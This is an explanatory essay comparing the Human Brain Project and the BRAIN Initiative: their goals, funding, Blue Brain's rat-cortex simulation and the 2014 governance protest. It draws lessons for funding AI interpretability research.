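# The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative: two ways to fund ambitious neuroscience, and what they suggest for AI interpretability

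## What the two programmes set out to do

The Human Brain Project (HBP) and the BRAIN Initiative are large public brain research programmes that both began in 2013. The European Union funded the HBP from October 2013 to September 2023. Its founders wanted to bring together in computers what scientists know about the brain, mainly by simulating it. The United States government announced the BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) in April 2013 to fund better instruments that many separate laboratories could use to record and alter the activity of brain cells. Several agencies take part, but the name usually refers to the part under the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

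The two programmes make a natural pair because both set out to study the brain in the same year, but their founders disagreed about what was holding neuroscience back. That disagreement now interests people outside neuroscience, including funders of research into the inner workings of artificial intelligence.

### Cells, connections and a gap in measurement

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nerve cells that pass on electrical signals. Each neuron receives signals from others through branching fibres. When the sum of those signals pushes its voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that runs down a single output fibre. That fibre meets other neurons at synapses, junctions where the first cell makes the second more or less likely to fire, usually by releasing a chemical. One neuron commonly has thousands of synapses. Their strengths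 change with experience, and most neuroscientists think the brain stores much of what it learns this way. Neurons that work together on a task, such as detecting movement in one part of the visual field, form a circuit.

In 2013 researchers could watch this system at two extremes. With fine electrodes, or with a microscope and fluorescent markers, they could follow individual neurons in a living animal, typically tens or hundreds at a time. With functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) they could cover a whole human brain, but fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which lags neural activity by seconds, and each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of cells. Circuits work at a scale in between, with thousands or millions of neurons firing within milliseconds of one another. A few laboratories had recorded far more neurons at once in tiny transparent animals such as the larval zebrafish,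 but nobody could do the same in a mouse or a person.

The scientists behind the two programmes drew different conclusions from this. The HBP's leaders argued mainly that neuroscientists already had a great deal of data, scattered over thousands of papers and laboratories, and needed a way to fit it together. Those behind the BRAIN Initiative argued mainly that neuroscientists still needed to collect the right data, which no existing instrument could do.

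### Two promises for one European project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the HBP. He already led Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue, and the HBP grew partly out of it. He publicly claimed that the HBP could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at cellular level within a decade. The cellular level was the demanding part, because the model would have to represent individual neurons, with their shapes, electrical properties and connections, and the human brain has 86 billion of them. *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a *Scientific American* reprint of a *Nature* feature of August 2023, traces the start of the project's troubles to this claim, which many neuroscientists did not believe.

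IRB Barcelona, a Spanish research institute in the consortium, described the project much as Markram did. On the day of the award in 2013, it said the objective was to apply supercomputing to simulate the complexity of the human brain. EPFL's *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* named Markram's team as both coordinator of the whole project and leader of its simulation platform. Markram had made the boldest promise about the project, and fulfilling it depended on that platform.

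The grant proposal was more modest. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, an evaluation for the European Commission, quote its aim as "to build an integrated ICT infrastructure enabling a global collaborative effort". ICT is information and communication technology, and the infrastructure in question was a set of shared databases, software and computers. The EU's public record of the first grant, on the database CORDIS, has much the same goal and sets out the work for the first phase: first versions of six platforms. They covered

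- neuroinformatics, which organises brain data;
- brain simulation;
- high-performance computing;
- medical informatics, which works with patients' data;
- neuromorphic computing, which builds chips on the model of neurons;
- neurorobotics, which connects brain models to real or virtual robots.

Simulation was thus one of six platforms, and the record gives no date for a simulated human brain. It also lists a new institute for theoretical neuroscience, competitive calls to bring in expertise the consortium lacked, and 116 participants besides the coordinator.

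The proposal said the infrastructure was "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", which could support either promise. Readers who shared Markram's view could take this to mean a working replica, while more cautious readers could take it to mean computers that perform some brain-like tasks without copying an actual brain. The word "ultimately" sets no date for either. The Human Brain Project's closing report of October 2023, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, picks out another passage from 2012, in which the consortium spoke of laying "the technical foundations" for a new kind of brain research. That choice may reflect hindsight, as the report's editors knew by then that there would be no simulated human brain and had every reason to choose a passage that did not mention one. But the CORDIS record supports their choice, because the written commitment was to infrastructure.

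The larger claim may have helped the HBP win its funding. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who had no part in the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won the money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". His guess can't be tested, but it is plausible, because a contest like the one the HBP won rewards a vision that politicians can repeat. The HBP was chosen as a "flagship" under a new EU scheme for ten-year projects on grand scientific challenges. Only one other project, on the material graphene, was chosen with it.

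Verdicts on the HBP depend heavily on which of its promises it is judged against. Scientific American treats simulating the whole human brain as the project's goal and reports that the project did not achieve it. Pipa and colleagues treat the infrastructure as the specific objective and count it as delivered. They do not dispute the facts, and also write that the human brain is still not fully understood.

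### From the Brain Activity Map to the White House

The American programme began with a proposal for a campaign to build instruments. Scientists first put the idea forward in September 2011 at a London conference organised by Miyoung Chun, a molecular biologist at the Kavli Foundation, a private funder of science. In June 2012 Alivisatos, Chun, Church and colleagues published it in the journal *Neuron* as *The Brain Activity Map Project and the Challenge of Functional Connectomics*. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, and it doesn't show the neurons' activity. Alivisatos and colleagues also wanted a record of the activity of all the neurons in a circuit, which they called a functional connectome.

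They proposed to start with simple animals and work up to humans. The first studies would use the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and then the fruit fly. Zebrafish, mice and the Etruscan shrew, one of the smallest mammals, would come next, followed by monkeys and humans. Much of the equipment did not exist, so they suggested developing nanoparticles that would sense the voltage of a single cell, and wireless probes small enough to sit in the tissue. Their strangest idea was a molecular "ticker tape". An enzyme inside the neuron would copy a strand of DNA, making more errors when calcium in the cell rose, as happens when a neuron fires. Researchers could in principle use the positions of the errors to work out when the cell had been active, without putting a wire into the brain.

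President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative at the White House on 2 April 2013. He proposed spending about $110 million in its first fiscal year, 2014, through three agencies: the NIH, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology. Private bodies such as the Allen Institute for Brain Science also made commitments. The stated goal was to develop and apply technologies that would give scientists a moving picture of the brain at work. This goal was looser than that of the Brain Activity Map because it did not include recording every neuron in any circuit or brain.

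Neuroscientists disagreed about the initiative. John Donoghue thought it could fill the gap between measurements of single cells and measurements of whole brain regions. Donald Stein thought it was a mistake to fund techniques before anyone had specified which activity they should measure. The psychologist Ed Vul worried that it would draw funds away from individual investigators. Stein's objection goes deeper than Vul's, because a programme that promises tools can meet its goals without explaining anything. The NIH asked a working group led by the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome to consider what to measure. Their 2014 plan emphasised developing technology from 2016 to 2020 and using it for discoveries from 2020 to 2025.

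An engineer can show conclusively that a new probe records ten times as many cells as the old one, but researchers had no agreed test for whether a simulation of a human brain was right. The Americans had chosen a goal they were much more likely to reach, and that choice alone may explain some of their better reputation.

| | Human Brain Project | BRAIN Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2013 to September 2023 | Announced 2 April 2013; first grants in 2014 |
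| Funder | European Commission, with national governments, universities and industry | US federal agencies (NIH, NSF, DARPA), with private foundations |
| Headline sum | €1 billion over ten years | About $110 million for the first year; the NIH plan asked for $4.5 billion over ten years (2016 to 2025) |
| Stated goal | Understand the human brain and its diseases, and ultimately emulate its computing abilities | Develop and apply technologies that show the brain at work |
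| Who led at the start | Henry Markram, EPFL | White House science office; for the NIH plan, Cornelia Bargmann and William Newsome |
| What they would build | Six computing platforms, one of them for brain simulation | Instruments to record, map and alter the activity of neurons |

### What the headline sums mean

The European Commission was to provide only part of the HBP's €1 billion. insideHPC's *European Commission Funds Human Brain Project Through 2020* (2015) describes the figure as an estimate of the overall budget, to which universities, industry and the member states' own programmes would also contribute. Slides that the Human Brain Project (2017) showed to its funders split the budget equally between the core project, which the Commission paid for, and "partnering projects", whose participants had to find their money elsewhere. IRB Barcelona also gave the EU's share as €500 million.

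The project received €607 million in total, but not all of it came from the EU. The HBP's closing report describes the figure as "including partner contributions", as does the funding entry on the *Human Brain Project* page of EBRAINS, the research platform that the HBP left behind. Scientific American attributes €406 million to the EU, while Pipa and colleagues write that the HBP received the entire €607 million in EU funding. Pipa and colleagues took other statistics from the closing report, so they probably took this one too and omitted the qualifier.

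The individual grants are consistent with this, adding up to €406 million. The Commission gave €54 million for the first phase, which ran to March 2016. Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission* reports €89 million for the following two years. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *The Human Brain Project has entered its third phase* (2018) gives €88 million for the two years after that, and its *Human Brain Project announces new phase* (2020) gives €150 million for the last phase, to 2023. Scientific American reports another €25 million of EU money for a supercomputing award in 2018.

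Partners therefore contributed about €201 million. The Commission paid roughly 81% of its planned half and the partners roughly 40% of theirs, so about three-quarters of the missing €393 million was money the partners were supposed to bring. The partners' figure is less certain, because a Commission grant is a signed amount, whereas a partner's contribution may consist of staff time or machine hours that someone has to price. The Commission spent less than half of the billion euros it is often said to have spent on simulating a brain, and the project also had five platforms that were not for simulation.

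Obama's $110 million was for a single year, while the $4.5 billion was what the NIH working group requested for ten fiscal years, 2016 to 2025. Congress was not bound by that request. If fully funded, it would average $450 million a year, compared with €100 million a year in the HBP's original plan and about €61 million a year in practice. The BRAIN Initiative was therefore considerably larger on paper, and some of what it achieved may be due to its size rather than its method.

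### Why a funder of AI research would look at them

The AI models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are very large collections of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers, billions of them or more, until the model's output is good enough. Engineers do not write the rules that the finished model follows, and they often cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal numbers and computations. For example, a researcher might ask which internal quantities lead a model to refuse a request, then change them to see whether the refusal goes away.

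Interpretability resembles neuroscience in that both fields study large networks whose parts researchers can observe but cannot readily explain. A funder with a large sum for interpretability also has to decide, as officials in Brussels and Washington did in 2013, whether to name a grand target or pay for tools, and whether to build one consortium or support many laboratories. Few fields offer an example of even one of these choices at such a scale, with the promises on record and more than ten years of results to compare with those promises.

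The comparison is limited because anyone with a model's weights can record every unit at every step and rerun the same input as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Interpretability researchers therefore hardly face the shortage of measurements that the Brain Activity Map was meant to fix. They have plenty of data but no agreed way of turning it into an explanation, which is closer to the problem that the HBP's founders described.

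## How a detailed brain simulation is built, and where it runs short of data

Markram started Blue Brain in 2005 with Swiss government money, eight years before the HBP began. Blue Brain published its first large model in 2015, and EPFL's *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015) described the project as "the simulation core of the Human Brain Project". The model represented about 31,000 neurons in a young rat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) explain which of the model's numbers they measured and which they had to fill in, so their paper gives a good idea of what simulating a human brain would have involved.

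### From slices of rat brain to model cells

The tissue came from the area of two-week-old rats' cortex that receives touch signals from the hind leg. The team cut it into slices 0.3 millimetres thick and kept them alive in a bath. They attached a fine glass electrode to one neuron at a time, injected current, recorded the response and filled the cell with a stain that made its branches visible. They did this with more than 14,000 neurons. Only 2,052 took the stain well enough to classify, and the team traced 1,009 of those in three dimensions. They sorted the cells by shape into 55 types. Slicing had cut off many branches, so the team used an algorithm to reconstruct the missing ends. They then made extra copies of each cell with slightly different branch angles and lengths.

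To compute how such a cell responds to a signal, the software divides its branches into short pieces called compartments, each small enough to have a single voltage. The voltage follows an equation that descends from Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on squid nerve in 1952. In one common form it reads:

C · dV/dt = Σₖ gₖ pₖ (Eₖ − V) + Σₛ gₛ(t) (Eₛ − V) + Σⱼ (Vⱼ − V) / Rⱼ + I

- V is the voltage across the compartment's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes.
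- C is the membrane's capacitance, the amount of charge needed to change the voltage by a given amount.
- The first sum covers the ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. For each kind k, gₖ is the conductance if every channel of that kind were open, pₖ is the fraction that are open, and Eₖ is the voltage towards which the open channels pull the compartment.
- The second sum covers the synapses on the compartment. The conductance gₛ(t) jumps when a signal arrives and then fades. Eₛ is 0 millivolts for the excitatory synapses in the rat model and −80 for the fast inhibitory ones.
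- The third sum covers the neighbouring compartments, where Vⱼ is a neighbour's voltage and Rⱼ is the electrical resistance between the two.
- I is any current that the experimenter injects.

A spike arises because pₖ depends on V. When the voltage rises far enough, sodium channels open and drive it higher, until the sodium channels shut and potassium channels bring it back down. NEURON, the program the team used, solves the equation for every compartment in steps of 0.025 milliseconds by default, so one simulated second takes 40,000 steps.

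Nobody had measured how many channels of each kind sit on each stretch of each neuron, so the values of gₖ were unknown. The team sorted recordings from more than 3,900 neurons into eleven firing patterns and combined these with the cell shapes to get 207 types of cell. For a sample cell, an optimisation algorithm tried different densities of up to 13 kinds of channel until the model's spikes had roughly the right height, width and frequency. The team then gave the same densities to other cell shapes, tested the results with further stimuli and kept about 40% of them. The test was lenient, since a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory type in the cortex) could lie five standard deviations from the experimental average on some feature and still pass.

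### Placing the cells and guessing the wiring

The team then filled a six-sided column with these cells. The column was about 2 millimetres tall, the full depth of the cortex, and had a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres. They counted stained cells in tissue from six rats to work out how many neurons each layer needed, and an algorithm picked a suitable neuron shape for each position.

They had no map of which neuron connects to which, and this was the largest gap in the data. Instead, an algorithm found every place where an axon (an output fibre) of one model cell came close to a dendrite (an input branch) of another. There were about 638 million such places, far more than the tissue could have synapses. The algorithm discarded 94% of them in three rounds:

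1. It deleted contacts at random, which removed the pairs of cells with implausibly many.
2. It deleted pairs that touched in too few places, because connected neurons in real cortex usually share several synapses.
3. It deleted further pairs at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched that in real tissue.

About 37 million synapses were left, forming 8 million connections between pairs of cells.

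Each synapse also needed a strength. Other laboratories had recorded from pairs of connected neurons, but only for a few types of connection. When the team put the published strengths into the model, the simulated responses were too weak. They concluded that the earlier experiments had underestimated the strengths by a factor of about three for excitatory synapses and two for inhibitory ones. They raised the strengths until the responses matched the recordings, and used averages for the types nobody had measured.

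| Ingredient | What the team or others had measured | What the model filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Cell shapes | 1,009 neurons traced in three dimensions | Cut branches, and varied copies for the remaining cells |
| Cell numbers | About 108,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, from six rats | The position of each cell |
| Electrical behaviour | Recordings from over 3,900 neurons | The density of each kind of ion channel |
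| Wiring | Spacing of synapses on axons, and details of a few types of connection | Which cells connect, and at which of 638 million contacts |
| Connection strengths | About 20 of 1,941 types of connection, half of them used only as a check | Averages for all the others |
| Input from outside the column | Fibre counts from a neighbouring area of cortex | About 147 million further synapses |

### How the model did against experiments

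Markram and colleagues write that their simulations reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". They had tuned parts of the model, such as the channel densities and synapse strengths, before assembling the network. But they did not adjust its cells or synapses afterward to make the activity look right, so comparing that activity with experiments was a real test of the model.

Its best result was a prediction about calcium, which makes synapses release their chemical signals more readily. Laboratory baths usually contain about twice as much calcium as the fluid in a living brain. At the laboratory level, most of the neurons in a simulated slice of about 140,000 fired together in bursts about once a second. At the lower level, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. The team made this prediction before testing it on real tissue, though the sample was small,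 with twelve slices from two rats. Nine of the slices burst regularly, about once a second, in high calcium, and only two burst at all, sparsely, in low calcium.

Another match supports the model's dendrite lengths and assumed synapse spacing, but not its choice of which cells connect. The model implied 184 million synapses in the column, including those from outside fibres, and a separate count with an electron microscope gave 182 million. But the team had calculated the number of outside synapses by assuming a fixed number of synapses per micrometre of dendrite and subtracting the local ones. Almost any local wiring would have given the same total.

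The team also compared the model with recordings from living animals. They imitated the flick of a whisker by activating 60 input fibres. As in real rats, most responses came within 10 to 20 milliseconds and inhibitory cells tended to fire first. However, fewer cells went quiet in the model than in the rats. The model also reproduced the findings that some neurons fire in step with the surrounding population while others fire more independently, and that groups of three neurons repeat precisely timed patterns.

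They ran all these comparisons close to the calcium level at which the network tips from irregular firing into bursts, about 1.25 millimoles per litre. They cite a range of 0.9 to 1.1 for living brains, rising to between 1.2 and 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. When they lowered the simulated level to 1.0, the three-neuron patterns vanished. The whisker recordings came from anaesthetised rats, for which a sleep-like level may well be right. Still, the team located the tipping point by watching how the network behaved, so calcium was a parameter they could adjust, even though they left the cells and synapses unchanged.

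Critics were more concerned with what the model left out. In MindBlog's *Hoopla over a bit of rat brain…a complete brain simulation?* (2015), the biologist Deric Bownds called the work a waste of money because real wiring keeps changing and the model's was "static". That is slightly unfair, as the model's synapses did weaken or strengthen over fractions of a second. But they could not learn, and Markram and colleagues themselves list plasticity among the omissions, along with non-neuronal cells, blood vessels and the chemicals that alter the state of whole brain regions. NeuroBanter's *A first draft of a digital brain* (2015) praised the effort but called it an open question whether anyone could extend the model down to the finer structure of neurons, or up to a whole brain in a body.

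The model also did not show what this piece of cortex does for a rat. The closest it came was an experiment in which many cells responded differently to inputs 150 micrometres apart. That is a step towards locating a touch, but the simulated tissue had no body or task.

### From 31,000 neurons to 86 billion

The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 2.8 million times as many as the 31,000 in the rat model.

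Multiplying the model's 37 million synapses by that factor gives about 100 trillion. But the 37 million includes only synapses between cells inside the column, and a whole-brain model would also need the synapses those cells receive from elsewhere in the brain. Including them raises the column's total to 184 million and the whole-brain estimate to about 510 trillion. This is probably too high, because about 69 billion human neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of them are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs. At the rat's rate of 5,900 synapses per neuron, the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would have about 95 trillion. Human cortical neurons are larger than a young rat's, so the true number may well be higher.

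The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments and synapses, so each simulated second of a human brain at this level of detail would take about 2.8 million times as much computation as a second of the column. Blue Brain's newest machine in 2015 was a four-rack IBM supercomputer, the 100th most powerful in the world. The largest model in the paper had seven columns, or about 217,000 neurons. If that model filled the machine, a human brain would need about 400,000 such machines to run at the same speed. Their combined peak speed would equal that of about 120 copies of El Capitan, the American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in November 2024. This is a rough estimate, since these simulations often depend more on moving data than on arithmetic. It also covers only running the model, and the team needed supercomputers to build it as well.

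Computers may eventually be fast enough to simulate a human brain, but researchers would still lack many of the measurements they need. Blue Brain had measured strengths for about 1% of the connection types in one small piece of a much-studied animal's cortex. Researchers would have to estimate a much larger share of the data for a human brain, because it has hundreds of regions and living human tissue is usually available only from operations.

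### Why matching the activity is not enough

Adjusting the unknown numbers until the model behaves like the real brain does not reliably solve this problem, as Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder showed in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004). They studied the pyloric network, a small circuit that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Its cells fire in a regular three-part rhythm, so it is easy to tell whether a model works.

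They reduced the circuit to three model cells joined by seven synapses. Each cell came in five or six versions with different channel densities, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths. They simulated every combination, a little over 20 million circuits. About a fifth produced the three-part rhythm. Roughly 450,000, or 2% of the total, also matched real animals on measurements such as cycle length and the timing of each cell. Some of these circuits had almost indistinguishable activity despite very different channel densities and synapse strengths.

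Testing for matching activity ruled out 98% of the candidates but still left 450,000 for a circuit of three cells. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more parameters than its output has independent features. Later work with stricter tests has found the same thing. In 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* described a set of model circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, even though 7 of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the allowed values.

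Any of the 450,000 models can reproduce the normal rhythm, but they behave differently when something disturbs the circuit, such as an injected current. People want brain simulations largely to predict the effects of disturbances like drugs and disease, and a model that merely matches normal activity may get those effects wrong. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* started from 100 different pyloric models with a normal rhythm and found that they tolerated altered synapses better than altered ion channels. If this held for rat cortex, it would be a concern for Blue Brain, whose channel densities came from fitting.

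Markram's team had a partial answer. They set the network's parts before looking at its activity and never fitted the network to that activity, so they were not simply choosing whichever of many circuits happened to match. But a wrong circuit could have passed the same tests.

### Models with one set of equations per region

Other researchers avoid most of the missing data by leaving out the cells. They divide the brain into perhaps 70 to 100 regions and describe each by its average activity. In one classic version, which Hugh Wilson and Jack Cowan developed in the 1970s, the excitatory cells of region i follow an equation like this:

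τ · dAᵢ/dt = −Aᵢ + F(a Aᵢ − b Hᵢ + G Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Aⱼ)

Aᵢ is the average activity of the excitatory cells in region i, and Hᵢ is the average activity of its inhibitory cells, which follows a similar equation. The constant τ sets how quickly the activity changes, a and b set how strongly the two groups affect the excitatory cells, and F is an S-shaped curve that stops activity from growing without limit. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from region j to region i. G scales all the connections between regions by the same factor, and researchers usually adjust it until the model's activity resembles a person's brain recordings.

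A model with 80 regions needs at most 6,400 values of W, and a brain scan that follows the movement of water along nerve fibres can estimate them in a living person in under an hour. HBP researchers later took models of this kind into a trial for epilepsy surgery. The values are not unique either, but with so few parameters a researcher can at least search most of the possible settings. The model can suggest where a seizure starts and how it spreads. But it has no neurons or ion channels, so researchers cannot use it to simulate a drug that blocks a channel or to identify which type of cell is at fault.

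Some models fall in between. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes one by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman that covered the whole human cortex with 22 basic types of simplified neuron. They took the long-range connections from human scans and the local wiring from the visual cortex of cats. The model produced waves like those in real brains, but small changes in its starting state could greatly alter its later activity.

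Markram objected strongly to large simulations of simple neurons. When IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced one on the scale of a cat's cortex in 2009, Markram wrote an angry letter accusing him of "outright deception of the public". Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* prints part of the letter. His objection was reasonable in one respect, since the number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of how closely it resembles a brain. The same caution applies to his own project, which used much more realistic neurons but inferred most of their wiring.

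### Was it too early to simulate?

By then the argument over detailed simulation was well under way. In January 2012 the Swiss Academy of Sciences held a meeting in Bern on large computer models of the brain, which became a hearing on Markram's plan for the HBP. In *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, Waldrop quotes one neuroscientist's verdict as "It's crap." In July 2014, as hundreds of scientists signed a letter protesting the HBP, the theoretical neuroscientist Peter Dayan of University College London called the aim of a larger human brain simulation "radically premature".

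Markram thought the data would never be complete. The 2015 model had 27,625 possible types of connection once the team distinguished cells by both shape and firing pattern, and no laboratory was going to measure them all. He argued that measuring them all was unnecessary because the facts about a piece of brain constrain one another. The same space limits the number of cells, the length of their branches and the number of synapses, so knowing some of these narrows down the rest.

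The best evidence for Markram's claim that building a model would expose mistakes in published data came from the neuron count. Earlier studies had put the density at 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, which was too low to account for the synapses in the column. The team recounted and got about 108,700. An electron microscope study from the same year also found that connected neurons share more synapses than a simple rule based on overlapping branches would predict, and the model's wiring algorithm produced a similar pattern.

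One of the critics' two main objections was that nobody had a connectome of the tissue. An algorithm can get the average number of synapses right but connect the wrong cells, and the model will then lack any circuit function that depends on which particular cells connect. Later work gives this objection some support. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* uses two versions of a later Blue Brain model, the original and one that the modellers had rewired. They named the rewired version after Casey Schneider-Mizell, who had helped to map the connections of inhibitory neurons with an electron microscope. The inferred wiring was good enough to start from, but measurements were still needed. Other groups have since built simulations directly on measured wiring.

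The other objection was that the project had no hypothesis to test. A scientist with a definite question, such as how a rat locates a touch, can leave out irrelevant details and learn something if the model fails. Without a question, it is hard to say which details matter or when the model is finished, and a faithful copy of the tissue might be as hard to understand as the tissue itself. Markram could reply that nobody knows in advance which details matter, so it is safest to include as many as possible and remove them one at a time. His team did this with the rat model, silencing different layers and cell types to see how the balance between bursts and irregular firing shifted. This would be very hard to do as cleanly in an animal.

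Markram was right that sparse data can predict a good deal about averages, and his critics never really refuted that. But to simulate the human brain within a decade, as promised, the method would have had to work for regions with far less data than this one, and to predict specific connections as well as averages. Neither had been shown when the HBP began in 2013, or when the paper came out in 2015. Blue Brain was a reasonable bet as a research project at one Swiss institute, but the evidence did not justify making it the public face of a billion-euro programme.

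### The end of Blue Brain

Blue Brain closed in December 2024 without a simulated human brain. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* still counts the mission as complete, meaning that the project had overcome most of the obstacles to semi-automatically building models of mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. It says the models represent average tissue rather than exact copies of particular brains, and that less well-known areas have only simplified models. According to Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources*, the project had modelled 88 billion synapses and 70 million neurons, which is about as many neurons as a mouse has and less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain.

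Its last large release covered two parts of the rat brain, the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the area of cortex that the team had started with. The project put the models and software online for anyone to use. The final versions of the two main cortex papers came out in January 2026, more than a year after the project ended. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026) describes the anatomy, and *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) covers the physiology and the simulated experiments. The new model has about 4.2 million neurons, which is 135 times as many as the 2015 model, but the human brain has about 20,000 times as many as the new one.

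## Who decided in the Human Brain Project, and how the 2014 protest changed it

Neuroscientists had criticised Markram's plan since at least 2012, but the HBP went ahead. They forced changes only after July 2014, when hundreds of them protested because the project's three leaders had dropped a branch of neuroscience from it. They objected both to the decision and to three people having the power to make it.

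### How the HBP won its money, and who controlled it

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, created the flagship scheme partly as industrial policy. In 2009 its officials feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. They called for proposals in 2010, and in January 2013 a jury of 25 experts picked the HBP and the graphene project from six finalists. At least one juror was a neuroscientist, but most came from other fields. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, saying publicity could harm them personally and professionally. Christoph Ebell, who later became the HBP's executive director, told the magazine that everyone in such a contest, including the scientists, has reason to keep promising more.

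EPFL coordinated the project, and an executive committee of three ran it: Markram, the neurologist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier. In theory they answered to a board of directors, but a mediation committee later found that Markram and two other scientists also controlled this board, and so controlled how money was divided among 112 institutions. Several board members, including Markram, had voted on funding for their own projects. Markram also belonged to all the boards meant to advise him.

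Frégnac and Laurent (2014) asked in a *Nature* essay, *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, why the Commission had given so much power to one university and three investigators, two of them on its faculty. They pointed out that space agencies and physics laboratories normally run projects of this size and have staff who know how to do it.

The Commission paid for the core project one phase at a time. Slides the Human Brain Project (2015) showed its funders include a further €100 million grant for October 2023 to September 2025, but the project ended without it.

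A laboratory that wanted to run a partnering project first had to win a grant from a national agency or another outside source. It then had to apply to the HBP's leaders, who would decide by their own criteria whether the work fitted. Frégnac and Laurent expected the leaders to ask for the laboratory's data as well. In return, the laboratory would get the HBP label but none of the core project's money.

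This arrangement made the project vulnerable to a boycott. The Commission could fund the core project even if neuroscientists objected, but about half of the planned €100 million a year depended on scientists choosing to apply. The project also needed their data, and Frégnac and Laurent warned that a boycott could leave its databases empty.

### The cut that set off the protest

The leaders started planning the second phase in January 2014, three months after the launch. In April they announced that it would contain much less experimental neuroscience. They dropped research on non-human primates and kept mainly human brain imaging and atlases.

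At the end of May the executive committee also cut the subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making. Its head, Stanislas Dehaene, withdrew from the second phase on 30 May. In Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan*, he said he was dismayed by the bureaucracy and saw "no need to rewrite the project only months after it came into existence". The project lost 18 laboratories along with the subproject. The protesters called this a "deletion", while Frégnac and Laurent wrote that the 18 investigators resigned when they heard of the plan.

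The leaders had some reason to put computing first, because the Commission department that paid for the flagship was responsible for digital technology. But the project also needed cognitive neuroscientists, because their experiments could test whether a simulated circuit could do anything that a brain does. The mediators later made much the same point. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP quotes them as writing that the absence of these researchers "undercuts the ambitions of integrating and validating multiple approaches".

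### The open letter

Zachary Mainen, of the Champalimaud Foundation in Lisbon, and Alexandre Pouget, of the University of Geneva, coordinated the protest. On 7 July 2014 the signatories of the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014) told the Commission that the HBP was "not on course". The Commission was about to review the project and its plan for the next phase, and most of their demands concerned that review. The blogger orso castano (2014), in *Human European Brain Project*, reprinted the full list along with the Commission's reply. The signatories wanted

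- reviewers from different branches of neuroscience who had no part in the HBP and declared any links to it;
- publication of the reviewers' names, their procedures and their findings;
- binding recommendations, including on how to divide the money among the subprojects;
- a way of choosing partnering projects that the HBP's leaders did not control;
- one or more of the reviewers to stay on in an outside steering committee, without taking HBP money.

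If the review could not deliver this, they wanted the Commission and the member states to spend the money on neuroscience more broadly, preferably through grants to individual investigators. If the Commission refused that too, they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge their colleagues not to.

The letter's signatories complained of a narrow approach and poor governance, and did not use the word "simulation". People could agree with these complaints whatever they thought of brain models. This probably helped the signatories collect more signatures, including those of theorists who build models themselves, such as Dayan.

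Nature counted 154 signatories when the letter went to Brussels. Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014) reported more than 500 three days later, and by 4 September there were more than 750. Early signatories included May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize that October for their work on how the brain keeps track of location.

Markram told Nature that the critics were a minority of the project's participants. He may have been right, since many signatories had never belonged to the project, and 750 people are a small part of a field with tens of thousands. But even without a majority, a boycott could do serious damage if it included enough of the laboratories whose grants and data the HBP was counting on, and many of the signatories ran such laboratories.

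### How the project and the Commission replied

New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* quotes a statement in which the HBP's members said they were "saddened by the open letter", which they thought divided the field, and invited the signatories to discuss their concerns. Markram called the complaints about transparency "entirely groundless". He nevertheless accepted several changes from the project's advisory boards, which admitted that opaque management had caused some of the tension. The leaders of the 13 subprojects would elect a chair who did not lead a subproject, and would elect the executive committee for terms of at most three years. Mainen thought these changes missed the point, because the HBP would still not represent neuroscientists at large.

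Meier, himself one of the three people in charge, saw nothing unusual in how the project was run. He told Nature that the computing side was happy and that biologists were perhaps less used than physicists to projects of this size. But the heads of big physics projects do not seem to have thought the arrangements normal. When the HBP later set up a group to redesign its governance, it brought in directors from the European Space Agency and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and they replaced most of the structure.

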